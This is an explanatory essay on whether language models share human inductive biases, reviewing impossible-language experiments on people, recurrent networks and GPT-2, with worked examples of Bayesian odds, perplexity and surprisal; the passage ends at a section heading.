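# Do Language Models Share Human Inductive Biases, and What Follows for How They Generalize Values?

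## What an inductive bias is and how two learners can share one

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. Children have inductive biases, and so do computer programs that learn from examples. Linguists have long argued about the biases that let people pick up a native language. Some, following Noam Chomsky, hold that people could never acquire certain invented languages, known as impossible languages, the way they acquire a native one. Researchers now also disagree about whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn the same languages easily or with difficulty as people do when trained to predict text. The answer matters outside linguistics because a model that has learned human values from some cases must extend them to others, and the examples alone don't determine how.

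Any finite set of examples fits many rules. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) illustrates this with a made-up word. Someone points at a blue triangle and calls it a "blick". One learner concludes that "blick" means triangle, another that it means blue thing, and nothing in the example favors either conclusion. More blue triangles would not help. The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this point. As *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) loosely states it, no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have produced the data. A learner that generalizes well does so because its bias happens to suit the world it is in.

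The standard example in linguistics is the English yes-or-no question. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?", and two rules would produce that result. A linear rule, based on the position or count of words, moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "has") to the front. A hierarchical rule, based on phrases and how they nest, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give the same result when the sentence has only one auxiliary, but different results when a relative clause puts another auxiliary ahead of the main one, as in McCoy and colleagues' example "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while the linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", which no speaker of English would accept.

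### Bias as starting odds

Bayes' rule shows how bias and data combine. Write H for the hierarchical rule, L for the linear rule and s for a sentence the learner hears. In odds form the rule is

P(H | s) / P(L | s) = [P(H) / P(L)] × [P(s | H) / P(s | L)]

The left side is the odds after hearing the sentence. The first bracket is the odds before hearing it, and the second compares how probable the sentence is under each rule.

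Suppose, using invented numbers, that people start with odds of 10 to 1 for the hierarchical rule and a model starts with odds of 4 to 1 against it. These starting odds are their biases. The question about the chuckling zebra is equally probable under both rules, so the second bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how many such sentences a learner sees. They do change after a sentence for which the rules predict different forms. If speakers mistakenly produce the form the other rule predicts 5% of the time, "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" has probability 0.95 under the hierarchical rule and 0.05 under the linear one, so the odds for the hierarchical rule go up by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19.

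| Odds for the hierarchical rule | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 to 1 (91%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| After any number of ambiguous sentences | 10 to 1 (91%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| After one telling sentence | 190 to 1 (99.5%) | 19 to 4 (83%) |
| After two telling sentences | 3,610 to 1 (over 99.9%) | 361 to 4 (99%) |

People's odds on the hierarchical rule remain 40 times the model's in every row, but after two informative sentences the model assigns that rule a higher probability than people did before seeing any. We therefore cannot infer a learner's bias from the rule it ends up with unless we also know its data.

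Much of the dispute over Chomsky's "argument from the poverty of the stimulus" is about whether children learn the hierarchical rule from data or are born preferring it. Chomsky held that children almost never hear questions that distinguish this rule from the alternatives, yet all of them learn it, so the preference must be innate. Critics disputed his claim about the data. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2020) cites a 2002 corpus search in which Pullum and Scholz found such sentences in natural speech. If a single one favors the hierarchical rule by a factor of 19, a handful could be strong evidence for it. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore et al., 2023) describes positions ranging from the view that any learner would generalize as people do from speech to children, to the view that only a learner with a hierarchical bias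 would.

Experimenters can avoid this uncertainty with networks because they choose the data. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025), each task has 100,000 training examples that fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule. A separate set of 10,000 examples fits only the hierarchical rule, so a network's answers on it show which rule the network is biased toward.

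A bias can also be absolute. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, distinguish biases that eliminate a generalization altogether from biases that merely favor another. In the arithmetic above, a learner that starts at odds of zero stays at zero whatever it hears. The claim that people cannot acquire a certain language is a claim of this absolute sort, and a learner that acquires the language slowly is not evidence for it. (Neither a child nor a network need calculate any odds. The arithmetic only keeps track of what its behavior amounts to.)

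### Language models and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Virtually all modern language models are transformers (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). A transformer is a neural network that passes each token through a stack of layers. In these layers, a component called attention combines information from other tokens. The model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

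Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a very large body of text. At each position, the procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents. With in-context learning, the user puts examples in the prompt and the model picks up the pattern from them, without any change to its weights.

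Many of the experiments on impossible languages measure learning by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with only three words, "red", "blue" and "green", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 on every token, so its perplexity is e^1.10, or 3, the number of equally likely words it is choosing among. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. Its loss is 0.223 on each of the four reds and 2.303 on the blue, which averages to 0.639, so its perplexity is e^0.639, or 1.89.

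Perplexity is an awkward measure of bias because it depends partly on the language being learned. If speakers of a language pick among three colors at random, no learner can get a perplexity below 3 in the long run, however well suited it is to the language. If they choose red 80% of the time and split the rest evenly, the lowest possible perplexity is 1.89. The difference between those figures comes entirely from the languages. Comparing two models on the same text is also difficult, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing only models that do this the same way.

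Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, consider raw loss incomparable across models because pretraining, vocabulary and even the random starting weights all affect it. They instead propose testing whether a model gives sentences of the language a higher probability than near misses, which are strings with a token or so added, deleted or replaced. This test makes the comparison within a single model, so the scale of the losses doesn't matter.

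### Architectural and acquired bias

A model's "inductive bias" can refer to either its architectural bias or its acquired bias. Architectural bias is the inductive bias of an untrained network, fixed by its design and training procedure. Acquired bias is the inductive bias a model has after pretraining, which then shapes how it learns from further examples. When an adult English speaker struggles with Japanese word order, the struggle reflects years of English and isn't evidence of what a newborn can learn. Likewise, the way a model trained on a large part of the web learns from new examples may reflect that training rather than its architectural bias.

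To measure architectural bias, researchers start from random weights and train a network only on the language or task of interest. Millière calls networks used this way "model learners", which linguists can use to test theories of language acquisition under controlled conditions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports that replacing fixed mathematical functions inside a transformer with ones optimized for a single dataset dramatically improved learning speed and generalization on every task tested. Improvements found on one natural-language dataset could carry over to others, but those found on algorithmic tasks generally did not. A transformer's inductive bias thus depends partly on design details that most users never think about.

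To measure acquired bias, researchers take a pretrained model and teach it something new. Warstadt and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a transformer for analyzing text. They pretrained twelve versions on between one million and one billion words, and added the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Then they fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes that differed in two ways. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had the word "the" before "a". Each test sentence had only one of the two cues.

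Nearly all the models could learn either kind of cue when it was the only one available. When both cues fit the training data, models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the superficial one, and only the 30-billion-word version favored the grammatical one with some regularity. A model can therefore represent a distinction long before it relies on it. Warstadt and colleagues also measured the strength of the preference by adding training examples that only the grammatical cue classified correctly. The billion-word models switched to that cue when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data, while models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on one million never fully switched. As in the odds example, the amount of evidence needed depended on the starting odds, which here were set by the amount of pretraining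 text.

Models can also acquire biases from data other than text. Vafa and colleagues pretrained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, then fine-tuned it on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If pretraining had given it a bias toward Newton's laws, those examples should have been enough. But the forces it predicted followed no sensible law, and the law they implied changed with the slice of data. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), pretraining on linear regression, the fitting of straight-line relationships, led a transformer to make transitive inferences from examples in its prompt. Given that A ranks above B and B above C, it put A above C.

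In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) use acquired bias as an experimental tool. They pretrain a network on an artificial language with one structural principle, then fine-tune it on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque, and take the final perplexity as a sign of how much the principle helps. Because the network has already been trained when fine-tuning begins, the experiment measures acquired bias, even though the pretraining used no human text.

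A pretrained model does not have a single acquired bias. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that the models could generalize more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. Ghosh and colleagues compared in-context learning and fine-tuning by checking whether both made the same strings probable or improbable. The two agreed when the model had only partly learned the language, but agreed less as it became more proficient. A result about what a model does with examples in its prompt may therefore not hold for fine-tuning on those examples.

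### Three meanings of sharing a bias

When researchers report that a model does or does not share a human bias, they may be referring to whether it finds the same languages easy or hard as people do, whether it makes the same choice as people when the data are ambiguous, or whether the same kind of internal mechanism produces the behavior. Evidence for one of these is often cited as evidence for another, but a model can match people in one way and not in the others.

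Two learners can find the same rules equally easy to learn and still prefer different ones. McCoy and colleagues trained a network that processes words in sequence and another built around sentence structure. Both learned to pick the right auxiliary every time, whichever rule the data clearly supported, so a study that measured only difficulty would have found no difference between them. But when the data were ambiguous, the first network chose the linear rule and the second chose the hierarchical one.

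Two learners can also agree through different mechanisms. Suppose one child takes "blick" to mean triangle because of a preference for shapes, and another does so because of an inability to see color. They agree about the blue triangle. But if both are then told that "blick" means blue thing, the first learns the new meaning readily and the second cannot, so they do not share an order of difficulty either. Something similar happened with neural networks. *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018) tested six recurrent designs, which read a sentence word by word. One consistently chose the hierarchical rule for questions with no hierarchical constraint built in. But when McCoy and colleagues later gave such networks a task about verb agreement, all of them matched the verb to the nearest preceding noun instead of its subject.

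Two learners can share a mechanism and still choose differently. In the odds example, the person and the model update by exactly the same formula but favor different hypotheses when the data are ambiguous.

Which meaning matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A linguist who uses a model to explain how children learn needs its mechanism to be somewhat similar to theirs. For people who work alongside AI systems, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, consider it enough for the results of generalization to match, whatever the process. That seems right for cases that someone has checked. For unchecked cases, agreement so far is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, nobody could have told the two children apart by testing them only on blue triangles.

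## 1993 to 2020: impossible languages tested on people and early networks

The boldest claim about human inductive biases comes from generative linguistics, the school that Chomsky founded. In Millière's summary of Chomsky's view, children have an innate language faculty, called universal grammar, that limits which human languages are possible. The supposed limit that researchers have studied most concerns counting. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys" because that noun heads the subject phrase, and it would still do so if the phrase were twice as long. An invented language could instead make the verb agree with whatever word is exactly five places before it. That rule also picks out "keys" in this sentence, but linguists know of no language that works that way. Hunter, in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based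 ones* (2024), states the claim carefully: the human language faculty accommodates links between distant words more naturally when the links depend on phrases than when they depend on a count.

### Impossible, implausible and unattested languages

An impossible language is one that people supposedly cannot acquire natively, though its grammar may be easy to write down. *Language Re-generation* (2026) explains that the obstacle is supposed to lie in the learner's mind. An implausible language breaks a strong tendency of the world's languages but is not clearly unlearnable. An example would be English with "the table on" in place of "on the table", because languages that put the verb before its object mostly have prepositions. An unattested language has a feature that nobody has found in a real language, but that absence may be an accident. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools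 for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, point out that migration and contact between peoples have shaped the historical record. For this reason, *Anything Goes?* (2025) compares models on unattested and impossible languages separately.

Linguists have not agreed on which languages count as impossible. Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993), in *Learning the impossible*, called a construction impossible if it conflicted with current theory and neither they nor their colleagues knew of a counterexample. They admitted that such verdicts can be overturned, citing a 1970s debate over whether any language puts the object first. Kallini and Potts count every attested language as possible and languages with no predictable structure as clearly impossible. But they expect to learn most from invented languages that resemble real ones, and linguistic theory determines whether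 those count as possible.

Linguists also differ on how strict the limit is. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes a weaker version of the claim, in which people have only a strong bias against these languages. A single child who acquired an impossible language natively would refute the strict version but not the weaker one.

### Teaching people invented rules

Smith and colleagues tested the claim on Christopher, a 31-year-old man who could not look after himself but could read and translate about sixteen languages. He scored between 40 and 75 on tests of non-verbal intelligence and in the normal range on most verbal ones. They reasoned that his language faculty was intact and his general intelligence impaired, so he should be able to learn any possible language but struggle with impossible rules. They recruited four first-year linguistics students as controls, who could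 fall back on general intelligence.

All five studied Epun, an invented language presented in their lessons as one spoken by a few people in Nigeria. They had to work out the grammar from example sentences with translations, and then translate new sentences. Most of Epun was ordinary, but it had several rules that the linguists considered impossible.

| Rule in Epun | Christopher | Four students |
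|---|---|---|
| To negate a sentence, put the verb before the subject ("came you" means "you didn't come") | More than half wrong at first, half right later | No errors |
| In the past tense, put the object first ("letter the boy wrote") | Wrong in every sentence with an object, in two rounds of tests | Only one made many errors |
| "She and I" takes the verb ending for "they", "he and I" the ending for "you" | Learned the ending for "she and I" and extended the pattern to "he and I" | One learned it, three used the ending for "we" |
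| For emphasis, add a suffix to the third word of the clause | Failed | All failed |

The emphasis rule ignores phrases. In "The man went yesterday" the suffix goes on "went", and in "Lodon went yesterday" it goes on "yesterday". The students said the rule baffled them, which is the study's best evidence that people resist counting rules. But they were studying linguistics and tried only hypotheses that made linguistic sense. Smith and colleagues suspected that people with less training might have done better. Christopher's failure is also hard to interpret. Smith and Tsimpli mention in a newspaper article that he fails to remember numbers, so he might have trouble with a counting rule in any subject. Bates (1997), reviewing the book that came out of the research, found him fascinating but was not sure that he was a true savant.

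The students mastered negation without error, and three of the four handled the past tense well. *Language Re-generation* therefore overstates the findings when it cites this line of work as showing that people fail to learn languages that violate the principles of natural ones. Smith and colleagues argued that the students solved these rules as puzzles, without using their language faculty. They may be right, but if general intelligence can substitute for the language faculty, then success at learning a rule no longer counts against the claim that the rule is linguistically impossible. To test that claim, researchers needed an independent sign of which capacity a learner was using.

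Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003), in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, looked for that sign in the brain. They taught native German speakers some real rules from Italian or Japanese, and some "unreal" rules that used the same vocabulary but violated universal grammar. They recorded brain activity during the task with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, describe two of the unreal rules. Learners formed a question by reversing the whole sentence, and a negative by placing a marker after the third word.

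Futrell and Mahowald (2026) note in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that the learners mastered the impossible version of Italian about as accurately as the real one, and at about the same rate. The learners responded faster when using real rules, but the main difference was in Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain long associated with grammar. Its activity increased during learning only for the real rules, and people who did better on the impossible rules tended to show less activity there.

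Musso's learners even mastered a rule that depends on the third word, as Epun's emphasis rule does. Adults can evidently use such a rule, so the difficulty in Epun may have been discovering it from examples. Yet this study, too, gets retold as a failure to learn. *Artificial grammar learning*, a page about research at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, presents it as evidence that people can learn a new language only if it follows the principles of natural grammars.

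The brain result adds less if activity in Broca's area isn't a reliable sign of natural grammar, and *Elucidating a statistical learning brain network*, which pools imaging studies of healthy adults, gives some reason to doubt that it is. It found that the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, was active when people learned artificial grammars as well as foreign ones, and that it responded both to strings that followed the rules and to strings that broke them. This doesn't contradict Musso and colleagues, because many artificial grammars don't violate universal grammar, but it suggests that the region does more than recognize possible languages.

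All of these experiments tested adults who already had a native language, but the claim is about how infants acquire a first one. Adults who learn an unreal rule may be solving a puzzle, and those who fail may be relying on habits from German or English. The experiments therefore measure something closer to acquired bias than to the bias people are born with. The decisive experiment would expose children to nothing but an impossible language, which Kallini and Potts rightly call deeply unethical, so nobody has watched a child fail to acquire one. Nor does anyone appear to have taught even adults the altered versions of English that researchers have since used to test language models, so there are no human scores to compare with the models' scores.

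### Reversed and scrambled English

Researchers can train computer programs on impossible languages, which they cannot do with children. Mitchell and Bowers recount that in 2008 Fong and Berwick trained a statistical parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, on text in which every second sentence had the order of its verbs and their objects reversed. Its accuracy hardly changed. In 2013 Fong and colleagues trained two parsers on the reversed questions from Musso's experiment, and both learned them reasonably well given enough examples. The researchers concluded that the parsers did not model human knowledge of language. But Musso's German speakers had learned reversed questions too, so the results for people and parsers were much the same on one of the few rules tested on both.

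Mitchell and Bowers then tested a neural network. They used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a recurrent design that carries a memory forward from word to word. They altered real English because, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, a language invented from scratch would differ from English in too many ways for anyone to say why the network found it hard. Their training text was about 90 million words of Wikipedia, and they made three altered versions of it. In each, they inserted a marker at a random point in the sentence and changed what followed:

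- In the reversed version, the rest of the sentence ran backwards. "The man whose dog barks likes apples" became "The man whose dog", then the marker, then "apples likes barks".
- In the repeated version, a random word appeared 23 times before the sentence resumed.
- In the shuffled version, a fixed code replaced every later word with another word from the vocabulary. The word order stayed the same.

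The researchers trained a separate network on each version and tested whether it predicted the right form of a verb, such as "barks" rather than "bark" after "the dog". In the test sentences, the alteration always came between the subject and the verb. They made the test especially hard for the repeated version by repeating the wrong form of the verb 23 times, so the network had to count to know when the right form should appear.

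| | Ordinary English | Reversed | Repeated | Shuffled vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verb form | 79.3% | 79.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| Standard error, in points | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network lacks a bias toward the grammars of human languages. The network's results on the reversed version were strikingly close to its results on English. The evidence is weaker for the counting rule, which matters most to the linguists' claim. The network did 6.1 points worse on it than on English, but with only a handful of training runs, the standard error of that difference is about 5.2 points. The experiment could easily have missed a real disadvantage of that size.

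The design also makes a finding of no difference more likely. Each network went through its 90 million words 40 times before the test, and all of the text followed the unnatural rule. That much training would overcome any bias short of an absolute one. A network could have done poorly on reversed sentences for most of its training and still caught up by the end, and a test of final accuracy wouldn't show the delay. The result therefore shows that the network can learn these structures, but it leaves open whether the network learns English more easily.

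Mitchell and Bowers also looked inside the networks. For a given sentence opening, they took the difference D between the network's scores for the singular and plural forms of the verb. They then computed the gradient g of D, a list of numbers that gives the effect on D of a small change to each weight. To compare two sentences they used the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

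If training moves the weights slightly in the direction g₁, which favors the singular in the first sentence, the value of D in the second sentence changes in proportion to g₁ · g₂. When the similarity is near zero, training on one sentence has almost no effect on the other.

In the network trained on ordinary English, the similarity was about 0.35 for different verbs after the same opening, but close to zero for entirely different sentences. The network seemed to handle agreement case by case, with no general mechanism. In the network trained on the reversed version, an ordinary sentence and its reversed counterpart had a similarity of about 0.7. These pairs share a verb, as Mitchell and Bowers acknowledge, while the lower figures come from pairs with different verbs. Mitchell and Bowers contrast the overlap with Musso's finding that natural and unnatural rules engage the brain differently.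 The contrast is suggestive, but overlap in weights and blood flow in a brain region are very different measurements.

Both sides later cited the experiment. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell note that Chomsky and two co-authors linked to it in 2023 to support their claim about ChatGPT, which is a different kind of network. They also complain that Futrell and Mahowald cited it among results that show the opposite.

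### Which rule a network chooses

Mitchell and Bowers gave their network plenty of evidence for an unnatural rule. McCoy and colleagues tested bias more directly in their 2020 experiments on English questions, by withholding the evidence that would decide between a natural, hierarchical rule and an unnatural, linear one. Their networks received a statement, followed by an instruction either to repeat it or to turn it into a question. In training, the networks had to repeat sentences such as "The newts who don't fly do see my yak", but never had to turn one into a question. When they had to do so in the test, a network following the hierarchical rule would begin with "do" and a network following the linear rule with "don't". McCoy and colleagues scored only this first word, because most networks garbled the rest of the question.

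They combined three recurrent designs with three attention settings: none, location-based and content-based. Location-based attention chooses where in the input to look without checking which words are there, while content-based attention takes the words into account. The table gives the share of test questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires. Each figure is the median of 100 training runs.

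| Design | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Failed the basic task | 43% | 64% |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

With location-based attention, GRUs and LSTMs learned opposite rules, though engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference to the range of values each network can hold in memory, which has nothing to do with grammar. A GRU keeps these values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM lets them grow, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words. Bounding the LSTM's memory raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing the bounds from the GRU's memory lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

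Networks with the same design could also score very differently. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90%, depending only on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. A single training run is therefore very weak evidence of a design's bias.

Only one kind of network reliably chose the hierarchical rule. It processed each sentence along its parse tree, a diagram of how the phrases nest, both when reading the statement and when writing the question. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on the verb-agreement task that every recurrent design got wrong. This success depended on the correct trees, which McCoy and colleagues had supplied. With trees that ignored the real phrases, the score on questions fell to 5%. Giving an ordinary GRU the correct trees as brackets in the text raised its score only to 35%.

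McCoy and colleagues inferred that a human-like preference for hierarchical rules may require syntactic structure built into the learner, at least when it learns from text alone. They were careful about extending this to children, who also have intonation and meaning to learn from and who learn a whole language at once, whereas the networks had a vocabulary of 75 words and learned one or two tasks. The inference was too pessimistic about networks. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2025 study in which language models without built-in trees applied the hierarchical rule to questions once the researchers changed what the models were trained to predict.

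## 2023 and 2024: Chomsky's claim and the GPT-2 experiments

After ChatGPT's success, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) brought the argument about impossible languages to the public in a New York Times essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They asserted that ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". They argued that explaining something involves ruling out alternatives. Someone who can explain why an apple falls, for example, also knows that it would not have fallen without gravity. In their view, universal grammar rules out alternatives for a child by limiting the languages the child can learn, but a program that learns whatever text it gets has no such limits. They concluded that such a program may predict sentences well but cannot explain the rules of English.

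Moro, Greco and Cappa reached a similar conclusion that October in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains* (2023). They argued that some languages are impossible for people, that language models have no equivalent limit, and that the models are therefore unsuitable for explaining the human language faculty, especially its basis in the brain.

The inference is sound, because if a learner learned every language equally well, its success with English would tell linguists nothing about why English has its rules. The premise that language models are such learners is more doubtful, since they could not generalize from English text to new sentences without some preferences. In 2023 it was not yet known whether they favor the languages that people favor. *Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) noted that proponents of the claim had cited only one experiment, Mitchell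 and Bowers's study of recurrent networks.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), Julie Kallini had just started graduate school at Stanford in August 2023 when she noticed that nobody had followed up on the 2020 study. Many of her fellow computer science students agreed with Chomsky on this point and expected that a transformer could learn anything. She and four co-authors, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this on GPT-2, a 2019 predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT.

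### What the perturbations do to a sentence

Kallini and colleagues made each of their languages with a perturbation, a fixed procedure that turns sentences of a real language into sentences of an invented one. The procedures work on tokens. GPT-2 splits "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." into nine tokens, including three for "bookshelf" ("books", "he" and "lf") and one for the period. In the table, ◆ stands for a marker that the researchers added to the vocabulary.

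| Language | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle control | Leaves the sentence alone | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | Draws a new random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | Uses one arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | Reorders each group of three tokens in the same way | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
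| Even-odd shuffle | Puts every second token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reverse control | Inserts a marker at a random point | He cleans his very messy books ◆ he lf . |
| Partial reverse | Also reverses whatever follows the marker | He cleans his very messy books ◆ . lf he |
| Full reverse | Also reverses the whole sentence | . lf he ◆ books messy very his cleans He |
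| Hop control | Replaces the verb's ending with a marker right after the verb | He clean ◆ his very messy books he lf . |
| Token hop | Puts that marker four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books ◆ he lf . |
| Word hop | Puts that marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf ◆ . |

There were three fixed shuffles, each with its own arbitrary orders, and three local shuffles, with groups of three, five and ten tokens. In total, there were twelve impossible languages and three controls. The hop languages use different markers for singular and plural, so "He clean" and "They clean" get different markers. In the example sentence, token hop puts the marker in the middle of "bookshelf", where no human language would put it.

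Each family needs its own control because markers change how predictable the text is. The position of a random marker can't be predicted, which raises perplexity whatever the word order. The reverse control has markers in the same places as the two reversed languages, so this effect cancels out when they are compared.

The design also avoids much of the difficulty of comparing perplexities across languages. Anyone who knows the rule can undo every perturbation except the random shuffle, so the altered text carries the same information as the English. A perfect predictor would therefore do equally well on both, as Futrell told Quanta Magazine. If GPT-2 does worse on even-odd English than on ordinary English, the cause is GPT-2 and how it learns. High perplexity on the random shuffle is not evidence of a bias, because the nine tokens of the example can be arranged in 362,880 orders and no learner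 can predict which one the procedure will draw.

### Perplexity during training

The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a version with somewhat over 100 million weights, on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to approximate what an English-speaking child might encounter. Every model started from random weights, so the experiments measure the architecture's bias. For each language they trained five models with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data, making 75 runs in total. Each run took 3,000 steps, or ten to twelve passes through the data. At intervals during training, the researchers tested the models on 10,000 sentences altered by the same procedure as the training text. These repeated tests showed how quickly the models learned, which Mitchell and Bowers' test of final accuracy could not show.

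The perplexity curves separated after about 500 steps. Among the shuffles, the random one had the highest perplexity, followed by the three fixed shuffles and then the local ones, whose perplexity rose with group size. The even-odd shuffle and the local shuffle with groups of three came closest to English, but English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages ended much closer to their control. In the hop family, the control again did best, though Kallini and colleagues call the differences "quite minimal".

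They published these results as curves. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later trained GPT-2 on most of the same languages and listed the perplexities, which give an idea of how large the differences are.

| Language | Control | Altered language | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 23.24 | 42.73 | 84% |
| Fixed shuffle | 23.24 | 36.79 | 58% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 23.24 | 30.28 | 30% |
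| Partial reverse | 21.00 | 23.08 | 10% |
| Full reverse | 21.00 | 21.24 | 1% |
| Word hop | 24.26 | 32.14 | 32% |
| Token hop | 24.26 | 26.22 | 8% |

In both sets of runs, shuffling hurt learning far more than reversing did. GPT-2 learned English written backwards almost as easily as normal English. The results differ on which reversed language is easier, since Kallini and colleagues found partial reverse slightly easier than full reverse. They also differ on word hop, which was close to its control in the original runs.

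Critics pointed to that closeness. Bowers and Mitchell count only two languages that were truly harder than English, and dismiss both. They argue that the random shuffle has no structure to learn, and that the fixed shuffle uses a different arbitrary order for each sentence length. A learner of the fixed shuffle therefore faces dozens of scrambled languages at once, which they would expect to be harder than learning one. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, repeat the objection and conclude that models learn impossible languages just as well as possible ones.

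The objection rules out the two languages it targets as evidence, but not the even-odd shuffle or the local shuffles. These apply one short rule to sentences of every length, and a perfect predictor would handle them as well as English, yet GPT-2 did worse on all of them. The complexity of the rule also doesn't explain why shuffling within groups of ten is harder than shuffling within groups of three. Kallini and colleagues point instead to information locality, the property that words that help predict each other are close together. On the other side, Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible variant was harder than English. That is accurate, but "harder" here covers both a difference of around 1% and one of 58%.

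Bowers and Mitchell also argue that GPT-2 was bound to struggle with a few languages, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that any learner must do badly on some. For them, the important result is that GPT-2 succeeds on others that people supposedly cannot learn. This is a better argument than the one in the New York Times, and it gives up the idea that the programs are unlimited in what they can learn. But it assumes that people would fail at these particular languages, which nobody has tested.

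Kallini and colleagues also presented their results as reflecting a continuum of impossibility, from random shuffles at one end to counting rules at the other. This part of the paper is weak. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that the ranking is arbitrary, because no theory specifies what makes one impossible language more impossible than another. A remark by Kallini and colleagues supports the objection. They suggest that people might find a fixed shuffle even less feasible than a random one, since they would have to master an arbitrarily complicated rule for word order. GPT-2 did better on the fixed shuffle, which is the reverse of the order they suggest for people.

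### Surprisal at the verb marker

The hop languages have the counting rules that linguists care about, but perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model learns them. Suppose one token in 30 is a marker, and a model trained on word hop gives each marker half the probability that the control model gives it. Averaged over all tokens, this raises perplexity by a factor of 2^(1/30), or about 2%, so a model could do badly on the rule and still have nearly normal perplexity. By the same arithmetic, a 32% rise like the one Jia and colleagues report would require the marker's probability to fall more than 4,000-fold, unless the markers also made other words harder to predict. The 32% figure needs to be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

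Kallini and colleagues therefore measured surprisal at the marker itself. Surprisal is the loss on a single token, calculated with a base-2 logarithm, so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. In the first test, the researchers averaged the surprisal of the markers in sentences that followed the rule. In the second, they compared the marker's surprisal with the surprisal, at the same position, of the token that would come next if the marker were left out. After "He clean", the hop control requires the marker, so a model that has learned the rule should give the marker a low surprisal and "his" a high one. If the marker had a probability of 1/2 and "his" had a probability of 1/64, the difference would be 6 − 1 = 5 bits. In word hop, the marker belongs after "He clean his very messy bookshelf", so the comparison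 there is between the marker and the period.

The models ranked in the same order on both tests. Throughout training, the control had the lowest surprisal at the marker and the largest difference between the marker and the next token. Token hop usually came second and word hop third. All three models learned where the marker belongs, but the counting rules were harder to learn, and clearly so on a measure that isolates them. Token hop had an advantage over word hop because GPT-2 reads tokens, which makes them comparatively easy for it to count, whereas a person is unlikely to notice that "bookshelf" has three tokens.

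### How the models solved the counting rule

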